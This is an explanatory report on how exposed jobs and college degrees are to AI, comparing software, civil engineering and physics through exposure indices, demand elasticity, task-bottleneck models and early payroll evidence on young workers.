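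### Robots for physical work

An AI system that can analyse soil data still needs a person or a robot to collect the soil. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) assesses the state of robotics, counting any autonomous machine that senses and acts in the physical world as a robot. Robots can perform about three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34 percent of working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but today's robots can do little of the work in nursing and general repair, even under carefully controlled conditions.

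Cost limits the use of robots much more than ability does. Robots can compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. A forecast that long is very uncertain, since a large market for robots could bring prices down faster. But robots currently cost enough more than workers that most employers have little reason to replace site workers soon.

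Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't do before. If they still can't do about a quarter of physical work and that rate continues, they will be unable to do roughly a fifth in ten years (0.25 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.20). Language models could speed this up by controlling robots directly. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test of handling objects with two simulated robot arms, compared with 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But a simulation leaves out many problems of a real workplace, such as dirt, worn parts and poor lighting.

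For technical graduates, how easily a task can be automated probably depends more on the setting than on whether the task is physical. A laboratory that moves thousands of identical samples between the same machines resembles a warehouse, where robots do well. Tracing a fault in a one-off experiment or inspecting the underside of an old bridge is more like general repair. A job with plenty of manual work can therefore still be a good candidate for automation if the work is repetitive and the surroundings never change.

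### The parts of a job that tests leave out

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But they argue that even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

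One part of technical work missing from these tests is working out what the problem is. When a factory manager reports that a pump "keeps failing", for example, an engineer first has to find out whether the fault lies in the pump, the pipework or the way the night shift operates it. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how models handle missing context by shortening GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what had been left out. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, but Epoch's results suggest that models still struggle with context.

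The tests also leave out most of firms' private information. GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. It also excludes some technical work that is hard to judge on a web page, such as back-end development (programming the servers behind a website or app). A firm can remove some of these obstacles by giving AI access to its records, but the AI would still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why an earlier design failed.

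These tests also don't capture responsibility for errors. A freelance client can reject a bad floor plan, and a GDPval grader can mark an assignment as lost, without anyone being injured. If a structural calculation is wrong, people may die, and the engineer who approved it may lose the right to practise. An AI system that is right 99 times out of 100 would do extremely well on either test, but an engineer who approves 200 of its calculations a year without checking them should expect about two to be wrong. As long as a person answers for such errors, someone has to check the work, and the time that takes limits how many engineers AI can replace.

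## When exposure lowers or raises demand for workers

The number of engineers a firm needs also depends on how much more work its clients order when engineering gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

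### Cheaper work and the demand for it

Suppose AI removes 40 percent of the hours that go into each unit of an engineer's output, such as one design. Labour is the firm's only cost, and competition forces it to pass the whole saving on to clients, so the price falls to 0.6 of its old level. If the elasticity is a constant ε, clients buy 0.6^(−ε) times as many designs, each of which takes 0.6 times as many hours:

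hours demanded = 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1−ε)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the hours demanded fall to about 0.77 times the old level. At 1 they don't change, and at 2 they rise to about 1.67 times the old level. The engineer's exposure score is the same in all three cases.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same threshold for any size of saving. If A is output per hour and w is the wage, the price is w/A and the labour needed is

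L = D(w/A) / A

where D is the quantity that customers buy at that price. A 1 percent rise in A changes L by about ε − 1 percent. Faster technical progress therefore creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and destroys them faster if it is inelastic.

Elasticity can change greatly over time. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so employment grew. Bessen's rough estimates put the elasticity of demand for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. He attributes this to people buying a product for its most valuable uses first. As the price falls, further uses become worthwhile, such as curtains as well as clothes, until few new uses remain. US makers of broadwoven fabric employed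 over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although trade accounts for some of that loss.

Fortune (2026) questions whether clients have much unmet demand for legal memos and financial models, and notes that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, uses tellers as an example of automation coinciding with growing demand. Both accounts can be right if demand grew for a while and then levelled off, as it did for cloth.

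Software may be at an earlier stage. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay, argues that demand for software is highly elastic, since the amount produced has grown a millionfold and people now make small programs that weren't worth the cost before. That growth doesn't measure elasticity, because computers also became cheaper and more common over the same period. Still, demand for software has no obvious limit comparable to the limit on how much people can eat.

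### When the assumptions fail

Labour is rarely the only cost. If labour makes up a share s of the price, cutting the hours per unit by 40 percent lowers the price only to 1 − 0.4s of its old level, and the hours demanded become 0.6 × (1 − 0.4s)^(−ε) times the old hours. The table shows this multiple.

| Elasticity | Labour is the only cost | Labour is half the cost | Labour is a tenth of the cost | Firm keeps the whole saving |
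|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

This difference matters for the choice between software and civil engineering. Developers' time is a large part of the cost of software, so faster development can make software much cheaper. The cost of a bridge is mostly materials and construction. If design is a tenth of the cost, saving 40 percent of the design hours makes the bridge only 4 percent cheaper, and the price elasticity of demand for bridges would have to be about 12.5 to keep the designers equally busy. On this count, civil engineers are worse placed than developers, despite their lower exposure score. But clients might use cheaper design to compare more alternatives or save steel, and design work could then grow even if no more bridges were built.

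The cost of running AI also limits how far the price falls. If that cost is a tenth of the old price in the original example, the price falls to 70 percent of its old level instead of 60 percent. At an elasticity of 2, hours worked then rise by 22 percent instead of 67 percent. If engineers are scarce, some of the extra demand will raise their pay, which limits the price cut further.

The formula also assumes that people do the additional work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI can fill new positions as well as old ones. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 at 8. The exact figures depend on the simulation's setup, but an elasticity just above 1 isn't enough to protect workers if AI can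 take much of the new work too.

Steele and Cruz illustrate how much depends on whether AI can replace people. Their imaginary firm makes reports from software (A) and analysts' time (H):

Y = (0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A higher ρ means that one input can more easily replace the other. With 10 units of each, the firm makes 10 reports. If the software becomes twice as good, output rises to 13.3 when ρ is −1 and to 14.8 when ρ is 0.8. The gap widens as the software improves further, because the same analysts can never produce more than 20 reports when ρ is −1, while output has no ceiling when ρ is 0.8.

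### The tasks that remain

This kind of ceiling comes from bottleneck tasks, which still need a person and so limit how much the whole job can speed up. The software essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Those numbers would fit if writing code had taken about a quarter of the time needed for a release. Making that quarter eight times as fast cuts the total to 0.75 + 0.25/8 = 0.78 of the old time, enough for 28 percent more releases. Possible bottlenecks, according to the essay, are deciding what to build, checking and answering for the result, and understanding the system well enough to do those things.

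Automating everything except the bottleneck can make the person who does it more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the version that Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out, output is

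Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of a task done by hand is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, and the worker can spend the hours saved on the remaining tasks.

In this example, a developer divides the week evenly among five tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on each. The table gives output as a machine takes over more of the tasks.

| Tasks automated | Machine quality 1 | Machine quality 0.8 |
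|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 (no developer) | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Even the worse machine raises output at first, because the developer does the remaining tasks better. But a firm can't assess tasks separately, because the effect of automating one depends on how many others are already automated. At a machine quality of 1, automating the fourth task first would have more than doubled output, but automating it after three others lowers output, since the developer now has time to do it better than the machine. With four tasks automated, replacing the developer would cut the firm's output by 80 percent, so the developer has a strong case for higher pay until a machine can do the last task nearly as well.

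The numbers are exaggerated, because spending five times as long on a design review doesn't make it five times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, output with four tasks automated would be 2.2 instead of 5. Higher output per developer also doesn't guarantee more jobs for developers. If AI removed 90 percent of the hours behind each program, customers would have to want ten times as much software to keep all the developers employed.

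Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their conclusion holds only while an essential task remains for the worker. Imas gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million on automating one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay a salary afterwards, but if it is the worker's last task, the firm saves the whole salary. He therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists mainly of driving, than about management consultants, who have much higher exposure scores. One reader of Imas's essay concluded that office workers may become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs abruptly when their last task is automated.

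The last task left to a developer may be deciding what the software should do. The software essay argues that better AI alone will not remove this bottleneck, because people will move on to harder decisions. This seems too confident, since AI struggles with missing context now but may not always do so. A civil engineer's bottlenecks include inspecting the site and approving the design. These look more durable, because inspection requires physical presence and approval requires a person who can be held legally responsible.

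### Chains of tasks

The order of tasks matters as well as their number. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps from a single request, leaving the data scientist to check only the report. They call such a sequence a chain. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the final result is right.

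As a result, a firm may give AI a task that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist can do the analysis in one hour. Checking an AI analysis also takes an hour, and 70 percent are right, so getting a correct one takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 hours on average, longer than doing it by hand. AI then drafts the report, which takes an hour to check and is right 90 percent of the time, so a correct report takes 1/0.9 = 1.11 hours on average. With the analysis done by hand, the two steps take 2.11 hours. If AI does both steps and the data scientist checks only the report, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the average falls to 1/0.63 = 1.59 hours.

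Letting AI do several tasks in a row saves work only if a person can spot a bad analysis by reading the final report. In structural engineering, a report can be convincing even when the analysis used the wrong load, so an engineer may have to step in and check the calculation separately. Civil engineering also mixes desk work with site visits, soil tests and public meetings, whereas a software developer can write, test and correct code in sequence at a computer. The developer's job would probably be easier to automate even if both jobs had the same share of exposed tasks.

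Demirer and colleagues tested this idea by combining the 2023 exposure ratings with records of Claude use. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they took the order from a business group's descriptions of office processes and, separately, had a language model order each occupation's tasks. In both datasets, the tasks people gave to AI came in consecutive blocks more often than expected by chance. People were also more likely to give AI a task when they gave it the neighbouring tasks, even when compared with similar tasks in other workflows. Among workflows with the same share of exposed tasks, those whose exposed tasks were scattered used AI for fewer of them. These results are correlations. People may give AI neighbouring tasks because those tasks resemble each other, though comparing similar tasks across workflows partly accounts for this.

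Automation can also happen suddenly when work is a chain of steps. If each of five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. A firm might therefore see little benefit from several generations of AI and then reorganise a whole department after the next.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks

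Automation's effect on pay and entry to a job depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks, and that experts can do simpler work but people with less expertise can't do the experts' work. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* gives Autor's example that an air traffic controller could do a crossing guard's job, but a crossing guard couldn't direct aircraft. If automation removes an occupation's easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

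Two clerical jobs changed in opposite ways as computers spread. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping tasks but kept problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their most demanding tasks and kept counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

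Autor and Thompson looked for the same pattern in 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new, and measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. A rise in an occupation's expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation per decade was associated with wage growth about 1.8 percentage points higher and employment growth about 5 points lower. But a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks was associated with both higher wages and higher employment.

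The pattern is statistically clear but explains only a small part of why wages grew faster in some occupations than in others. The measure of expertise can also underrate technical work. "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" is a task for physicists, but it gets a fairly low expertise score because the words are common. The model also assumes elastic demand, and Autor and Thompson accept that employment of accounting clerks may have declined partly because firms needed no more bookkeeping. More recent evidence on pay is consistent with this pattern. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries, which found that jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI offered slightly higher wages after ChatGPT appeared.

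Routine corrections and documentation are the easier tasks for a software developer who designs systems, so automating them should raise both pay and the standard for entry. For a programmer who mainly turns other people's specifications into code, writing code is the expert task. If AI does it, the theory predicts lower pay and more competition from people with less training, provided the job survives.

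AI could raise or lower demand for civil engineers, depending on which tasks it takes over. Drafting reports is fairly easy work, but reliably calculating loads is some of the work that requires a degree. If AI did those calculations, a technician might prepare designs that only an engineer could prepare before. Where the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the designs, the technician still couldn't take over the whole job, so the licence would protect engineers' pay more than their ability to calculate loads would.

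### When AI does the juniors' work

A profession's newest members do many of its easier tasks. If AI takes over those tasks but not the senior members' tasks, the profession can become both better paid and harder to enter. This can happen without layoffs. The software essay points out that layoffs are expensive and lose knowledge of how the firm works, whereas leaving vacancies unfilled reduces staff by as much within a few years. In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 human jobs lost, and layoffs for the rest. Some US payroll data on young workers fit this pattern, though researchers dispute the cause.

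The effect on training takes longer to appear. Suppose a firm has 25 senior developers, one of whom retires each year, and hires one graduate a year who becomes senior after five years. If it starts hiring a graduate only every second year, it will still have 25 seniors after five years, because the juniors it already hired will become senior. Ten years after that, it will have 20. The firm may need fewer seniors by then, but if it doesn't, it can't train replacements quickly. Each firm also has a reason to let others pay for training and then hire the people they trained, which could leave the whole industry short of senior developers.

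Exposure scores can't measure this loss because they count only a task's output. Junior developers also learn how a large program works by correcting small errors, and junior engineers learn what a sound design looks like by drafting reports. Demirer and colleagues mention another 2026 paper, by Trammell, that models how doing one task makes workers better at others.

AI may also help beginners. Steele and Cruz describe two experiments. In one, 453 professionals, including marketers and grant writers, did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. In the other, about 5,000 call-centre workers received suggested replies from AI and resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The less skilled workers gained most in both experiments, which makes juniors cheaper to employ relative to what they produce. But both experiments measured performance with the tool, and someone can write better reports with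 AI without learning to recognise a bad one.

Civil engineering probably has more protection here than software. Juniors still have to visit sites, collect measurements and see how designs turn out, and they learn from that work. US states also generally require several years of supervised experience for an engineering license, so a profession that stopped hiring graduates would eventually run out of people allowed to approve its designs. Software firms have no such requirement, and AI is best at the well-specified coding they used to give beginners.

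## Turning job scores into scores for degrees

Degree-level exposure is the average exposure of the jobs that a degree's graduates take, weighted by the share who take each job. Researchers calculate it by combining an exposure index with a survey that records people's degrees and jobs. The resulting scores are affected by any problems with the index, including the marked disagreements that Steele and Cruz found between indices, and by problems with the survey.

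### Physics and civil engineering by hand

The standard procedure is to find which jobs a degree's recent graduates hold, multiply each job's score by the share who hold it, and add the results:

D = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here pᵢ is the share of the degree's working graduates who hold job i, and sᵢ is that job's exposure score. The shares add up to 1.

The table applies this to two degrees. The scores for developers and engineers are the illustrative betas from the earlier six-task examples. The other scores and all the shares are invented.

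| Job | Score | Physics graduates | Share × score | Civil engineering graduates | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.67 | 30% | 0.201 | 10% | 0.067 |
| Engineer | 0.42 | 20% | 0.084 | 70% | 0.294 |
| Financial analyst | 0.60 | 20% | 0.120 | 5% | 0.030 |
| Laboratory scientist | 0.30 | 20% | 0.060 | 0% | 0 |
| Schoolteacher | 0.35 | 10% | 0.035 | 0% | 0 |
| Construction manager | 0.30 | 0% | 0 | 15% | 0.045 |
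| Degree | | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.44 |

Physics scores as slightly more exposed, mainly because so many of its graduates write software. But none of the jobs in the table scores near 0.50. Physics graduates who become developers have much more exposed jobs than the degree's score suggests, and those who work in laboratories have much less exposed ones. The civil engineering score describes a typical graduate better, since 70 percent of civil engineering graduates have a job that scores 0.42.

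Such concentration makes the degree's score depend heavily on one rating. If new raters gave engineers 0.60 instead of 0.42, civil engineering would rise to 0.56 and physics only to 0.54, reversing their order. Either rating is plausible for a civil engineer, depending on how much of the week they spend on design work.

### Three published versions

The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the National Survey of College Graduates, with about 376,000 responses from graduates of all ages between 2013 and 2021. Its job scores come from a 2023 version of the ability scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans, which has separate scores for exposure to language modelling and to image generation. It converts each degree group's average to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean of all the groups. The table shows five of the nine groups.

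| Group of degrees | Language modelling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and computer science | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Engineering and technology | −0.15 | 1.67 |
| Physical sciences | −0.60 | 0.41 |
| Education | 0.68 | −0.69 |
| Biological and health sciences | −2.02 | −1.09 |

A score of zero in this table means average for a degree. The average graduate's job is already 0.76 standard deviations above the average occupation in exposure to language modelling, so engineering's score of −0.15 doesn't mean that engineering has little exposure to language models.

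The image scores need more caution. Among single majors, civil engineering has the second-highest score for image generation, 2.25, just behind computer and systems engineering. Presumably the raters associated making pictures with abilities that civil engineers need, such as imagining how parts fit together. This association is weak evidence that an image generator could do a civil engineer's work.

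Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, instead use GPT-4's beta scores from 2023. They take job shares from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, and include only workers aged 22 to 27 from 2009 to 2019. They sort 39 groups of degrees into five bands by exposure. Computer science is among the most exposed, and they also class engineering as highly exposed.

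Goldman Sachs published a third version in June 2026 as part of a study of enrolment. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists used the same census survey for 2022 to 2024 to find where graduates of more than 180 majors worked. *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026), a blog post that quotes the bank's note, adds that they counted only full-time workers aged 21 to 30. They weighted the share of graduates in each of more than 300 occupations by the bank's own score for the risk that AI will displace workers in that occupation. Computer science, statistics, and management and quantitative methods have the highest risk. Pharmacy, nursing and education have some of the lowest, and engineering is relatively low.

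The job shares in this index are based on real labour-market outcomes, but the displacement scores are judgements about what AI will do. Lichtenberg's description of the index as based on real outcomes rather than hypothetical exposure is therefore only partly true.

| | Federal Reserve | Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | All ages, 2013–2021 | Aged 22–27, 2009–2019 | Aged 21–30, 2022–2024 |
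| Degrees | 136 fields, also in nine groups | 39 groups | More than 180 majors |
| Job scores | Abilities related to AI | Beta | Displacement risk |
| Computing | High | High | High |
| Engineering | About average for language, highest for images | High | Relatively low |

### Why engineering is high in one ranking and low in another

The job shares probably explain little of the disagreement over engineering. Of the three versions, the two that disagree most clearly use the same census survey and graduates of similar ages. The job scores differ more. Engineers do a lot of writing, calculating and data analysis that AI could speed up, so they score fairly high on beta.

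A displacement score also has to account for whether the employer would still need the engineer. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) considers how repetitive the tasks are, what happens if AI makes an error, how the tasks depend on each other, and how valuable the exposed tasks are compared with the worker's wage. With these factors included, air traffic controllers and radiologists are among the occupations with the lowest risk, though both work largely with information on screens, while computer programmers are among those with the highest.

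Much engineering work resembles the low-risk jobs on these points. A wrong load calculation can kill people, and one changed dimension can affect every other part of a design. Site visits matter too. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers, who are also exposed to AI but have less structured tasks and often have to be at the site. The same is true of civil engineers.

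Suppose an index halves the engineer's score from 0.42 to 0.21 to allow for all this, and leaves the other job scores in the example unchanged. The score for a civil engineering degree then falls from 0.44 to 0.29, while the score for physics falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. Civil engineering now looks like one of the safer choices, although the graduates still have the same jobs.

Education degrees show the same conflict. The Federal Reserve ranks mathematics teacher education fourth among all majors for exposure to language modelling, but Goldman Sachs puts education near the bottom for displacement risk. Teachers use language all day, which raises their exposure on a measure based on abilities, but a school can't easily replace them with a chatbot.

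Displacement risk is closer to what most students want to know, but estimating it requires more guesses. A wrong guess about how much employers fear errors would shift the scores of every engineering degree at once. Beta is a narrower measure that someone could in principle check by timing tasks. Engineering can have a high beta and a low displacement score because AI may change much of the work without removing the need for engineers.

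### Scoring the courses instead

Another approach scores what students learn instead of scoring jobs. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) analysed course descriptions from 1,019 US colleges and universities, which enrol more than half of the students at the country's non-profit four-year institutions.

The method uses the same kind of verb-and-object pairs as Webb's patent index, but takes them from the course descriptions. A Stanford course in data journalism, for example, yields "analyze data", "tell stories" and "use databases". Light removes administrative sentences about matters such as prerequisites, and keeps only pairs that also appear in a patent title or an O*NET task. For exposure to language models, each pair gets the average 2023 exposure rating of the O*NET tasks that contain it. The score for a field of study is

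E = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

where xⱼ is pair j's share of all the pairs in the field's course descriptions, and wⱼ is its average rating. If half of a field's pairs were "solve problem" with a rating of 0.6, 30 percent were "analyze data" at 0.8 and 20 percent were "build apparatus" at 0.1, the field would score 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.56. (These numbers are invented.)

Exposure scores for the 52 fields cluster about half a standard deviation above the score for the average occupation. Statistics and computer science score highest, followed by English and the social sciences. Engineering, business, biology and the skilled trades score lower. Light also calculated exposure using AI patents. By that measure, exposure has risen steadily since the early 2010s as data analysis has spread into fields such as public health and education.

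High exposure means that a language model could do much of the coursework. This affects learning most immediately, because students can hand in work they didn't do and teachers can't easily tell. A physics student who lets AI solve every problem set may pass the homework but be unable to spot wrong answers later in a job where the remaining work is checking AI's calculations.

Highly exposed coursework may still be worth taking. Light points out that schools teach basic arithmetic even though machines have long been able to do it, because later learning depends on it. People may also need a skill in order to supervise a machine that has it. For example, a structural mechanics course could be highly exposed and still teach engineers what they need to know to reject a bad design.

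Coursework is also only a rough guide to jobs. Light ranked pairs of fields and occupations by how similar their tasks were, and compared this with how often graduates of each field work in each occupation. The rank correlation was 0.31, so one ranking accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Light reasonably treats this as support for the measure, since O*NET's task lists are short and graduates also choose jobs for pay or location. But a correlation this weak is of limited use for predicting a career. For example, a physics graduate who joins a bank may never use most of what the course descriptions mention.

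Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, built a second measure of coursework from 3 million syllabi. They calculated how closely each course's learning objectives resemble each task in O*NET, multiplied each similarity by the task's beta, and added up the products. Computing courses score 0.02 standard deviations above the average course, engineering courses 0.10 below it, and physical science courses 0.31 below it.

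Computing is therefore about average on this measure and close to the top on Light's, probably because Frank and colleagues add up similarities without dividing by how much a course resembles work in general. A syllabus that uses workplace language is somewhat similar to thousands of tasks, so its score rises even if the tasks it resembles most aren't exposed. Courses in the construction trades score 0.25 above average, well ahead of computing, which is hard to believe if the score measures what a language model could do. Light's formula avoids this problem by using shares of a field's tasks, and is probably the better guide to differences between subjects.

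The syllabus data provide some evidence against avoiding exposed courses. Among graduates who started their first job after ChatGPT's release, those whose coursework was one standard deviation more exposed had job searches about 3.6 days shorter, after controlling for field of study, university and other factors. The difference is small, and because students choose their own programmes, it doesn't show that exposed courses help people find work. But it counts against the idea that employers have stopped valuing whatever AI can do.

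### Where the average misleads

Job shares are always somewhat old, but newer ones can include changes that AI has already caused. Eckhardt and Goldschlag stop at 2019 to exclude the effects of both AI and the pandemic. Goldman Sachs uses 2022 to 2024, which is closer to what today's students will face.

Those changes could make a degree look safer as its prospects get worse. In the physics example, if firms hired fewer junior developers and two thirds of the physics graduates who would have written software took shop jobs with a score of 0.10 instead, the degree's exposure would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. For the same reason, a degree can get a low score when underemployment is high, meaning that many of its graduates work in jobs that don't usually require a degree. Anyone comparing degrees should check underemployment separately.

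So far there is little sign of such a shift. Eckhardt and Goldschlag find that the great majority of young computer science graduates still work in computing and mathematical jobs, and that the share in 2023 and 2024 was less than one percentage point below its pre-pandemic level. They find similar stability for other exposed degrees. However, their comparison uses broad groups of occupations, so it would miss a move from programming to technical support, and it leaves out unemployed graduates who are holding out for a job in their field. Still, the job shares are probably less out of date than the 2023 exposure ratings used with them.

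The age of the graduates matters as well as the year. In the Federal Reserve's data, 30 percent of people with engineering and technology degrees are engineers, 15 percent work in computing and mathematics, and 25 percent are managers. Many of the managers presumably started as engineers. New graduates are unlikely to become managers straight away, so a score that includes people in their fifties describes a whole career better than it does a first job.

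Broad groups hide large differences between degrees. The physical sciences have below-average exposure to language modelling in the Federal Reserve's nine groups, yet astronomy and astrophysics, presumably part of that group, has the highest score of any single major, 1.93. An index that treats engineering as one degree gives civil and computer engineers the same score, although they do very different work.

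Finer groups contain fewer people, which makes their scores less reliable. Only 0.02 percent of graduates studied astronomy, so its first place may be partly due to chance. In the physics example, the job scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across graduates. If the survey included 50 physics graduates, the standard error of the degree's score would be 0.15/√50, or about 0.02, even if every job score were exactly right. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between small majors.

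Physics is particularly hard to score because so many of its graduates go on to a doctorate. Someone who starts a doctorate at 22 may not take a permanent job until 28 or later, outside the age range that Eckhardt and Goldschlag use. The score therefore mostly reflects physics graduates who stopped earlier, and is of little use to a future research physicist. The Federal Reserve finds that people with graduate degrees generally have more exposed jobs than those with only a bachelor's, and that doctorates in science and engineering have the highest exposure to image generation of any type of graduate degree. Its ranking of majors stayed much the same when it left out everyone with a graduate degree, but leaving them out could still matter for physics, where they are so common.

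An average also can't show whether graduates have alternatives. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, a study of graduates' later employment, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) separate majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed jobs from majors whose graduates could also take less exposed ones. On the invented numbers, physics has the higher average but offers more alternatives if software jobs become scarce, because 70 percent of its graduates do other kinds of work. Civil engineering has no such variety if engineering jobs become scarce. The value of these alternatives depends on how easily people can switch. A developer with a physics degree may need a teaching certificate to work in a school, and a laboratory may prefer to hire someone who has done lab work for the past five years.

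The same degree can also have different exposure scores at different universities. Light finds that research universities offer more exposed coursework than teaching-focused institutions in the same field, mostly because they offer a different range and level of courses, not because they teach the same course differently. Frank and colleagues find the opposite pattern across institutions as a whole. Princeton's courses score about 1.4 standard deviations below average, and New Mexico Junior College's about 1.6 above. Frank and colleagues attribute this to community colleges describing their courses in terms of workplace tasks, so the gap probably reflects how colleges write syllabi more than what AI can do.

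Job shares vary between universities too. One physics department may send many of its graduates to nearby software firms, while another sends most of them to doctoral programmes. A national average hides this difference. If a department publishes what its graduates do, a student can use those shares in the formula instead. For a degree as varied as physics, this could change the result more than switching national surveys would.

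## What has happened to graduates in exposed fields

A degree's exposure score doesn't measure whether its graduates find work, so researchers have compared how young Americans in more and less exposed jobs, industries and majors have fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On most measures, the more exposed groups have done worse. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, because rising interest rates, remote work and a correction in technology hiring affected many of the same people at about the same time.

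### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by GPT-4's beta scores from 2023 and divided them into fifths.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

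The 19 percent shortfall may partly reflect young people taking less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If each group starts with 100 young workers and ten move from the exposed group to the other, the groups end up with 90 and 110 workers. That is a shortfall of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. The real figures look similar, since total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so young workers as a whole still fell behind older ones.

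The gap comes from hiring. Young workers' likelihood of leaving their firms fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the difference. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automated use, where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. The relationship weakened with age, and there was no similar relationship for augmentation, where people work with Claude on a task. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, though tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

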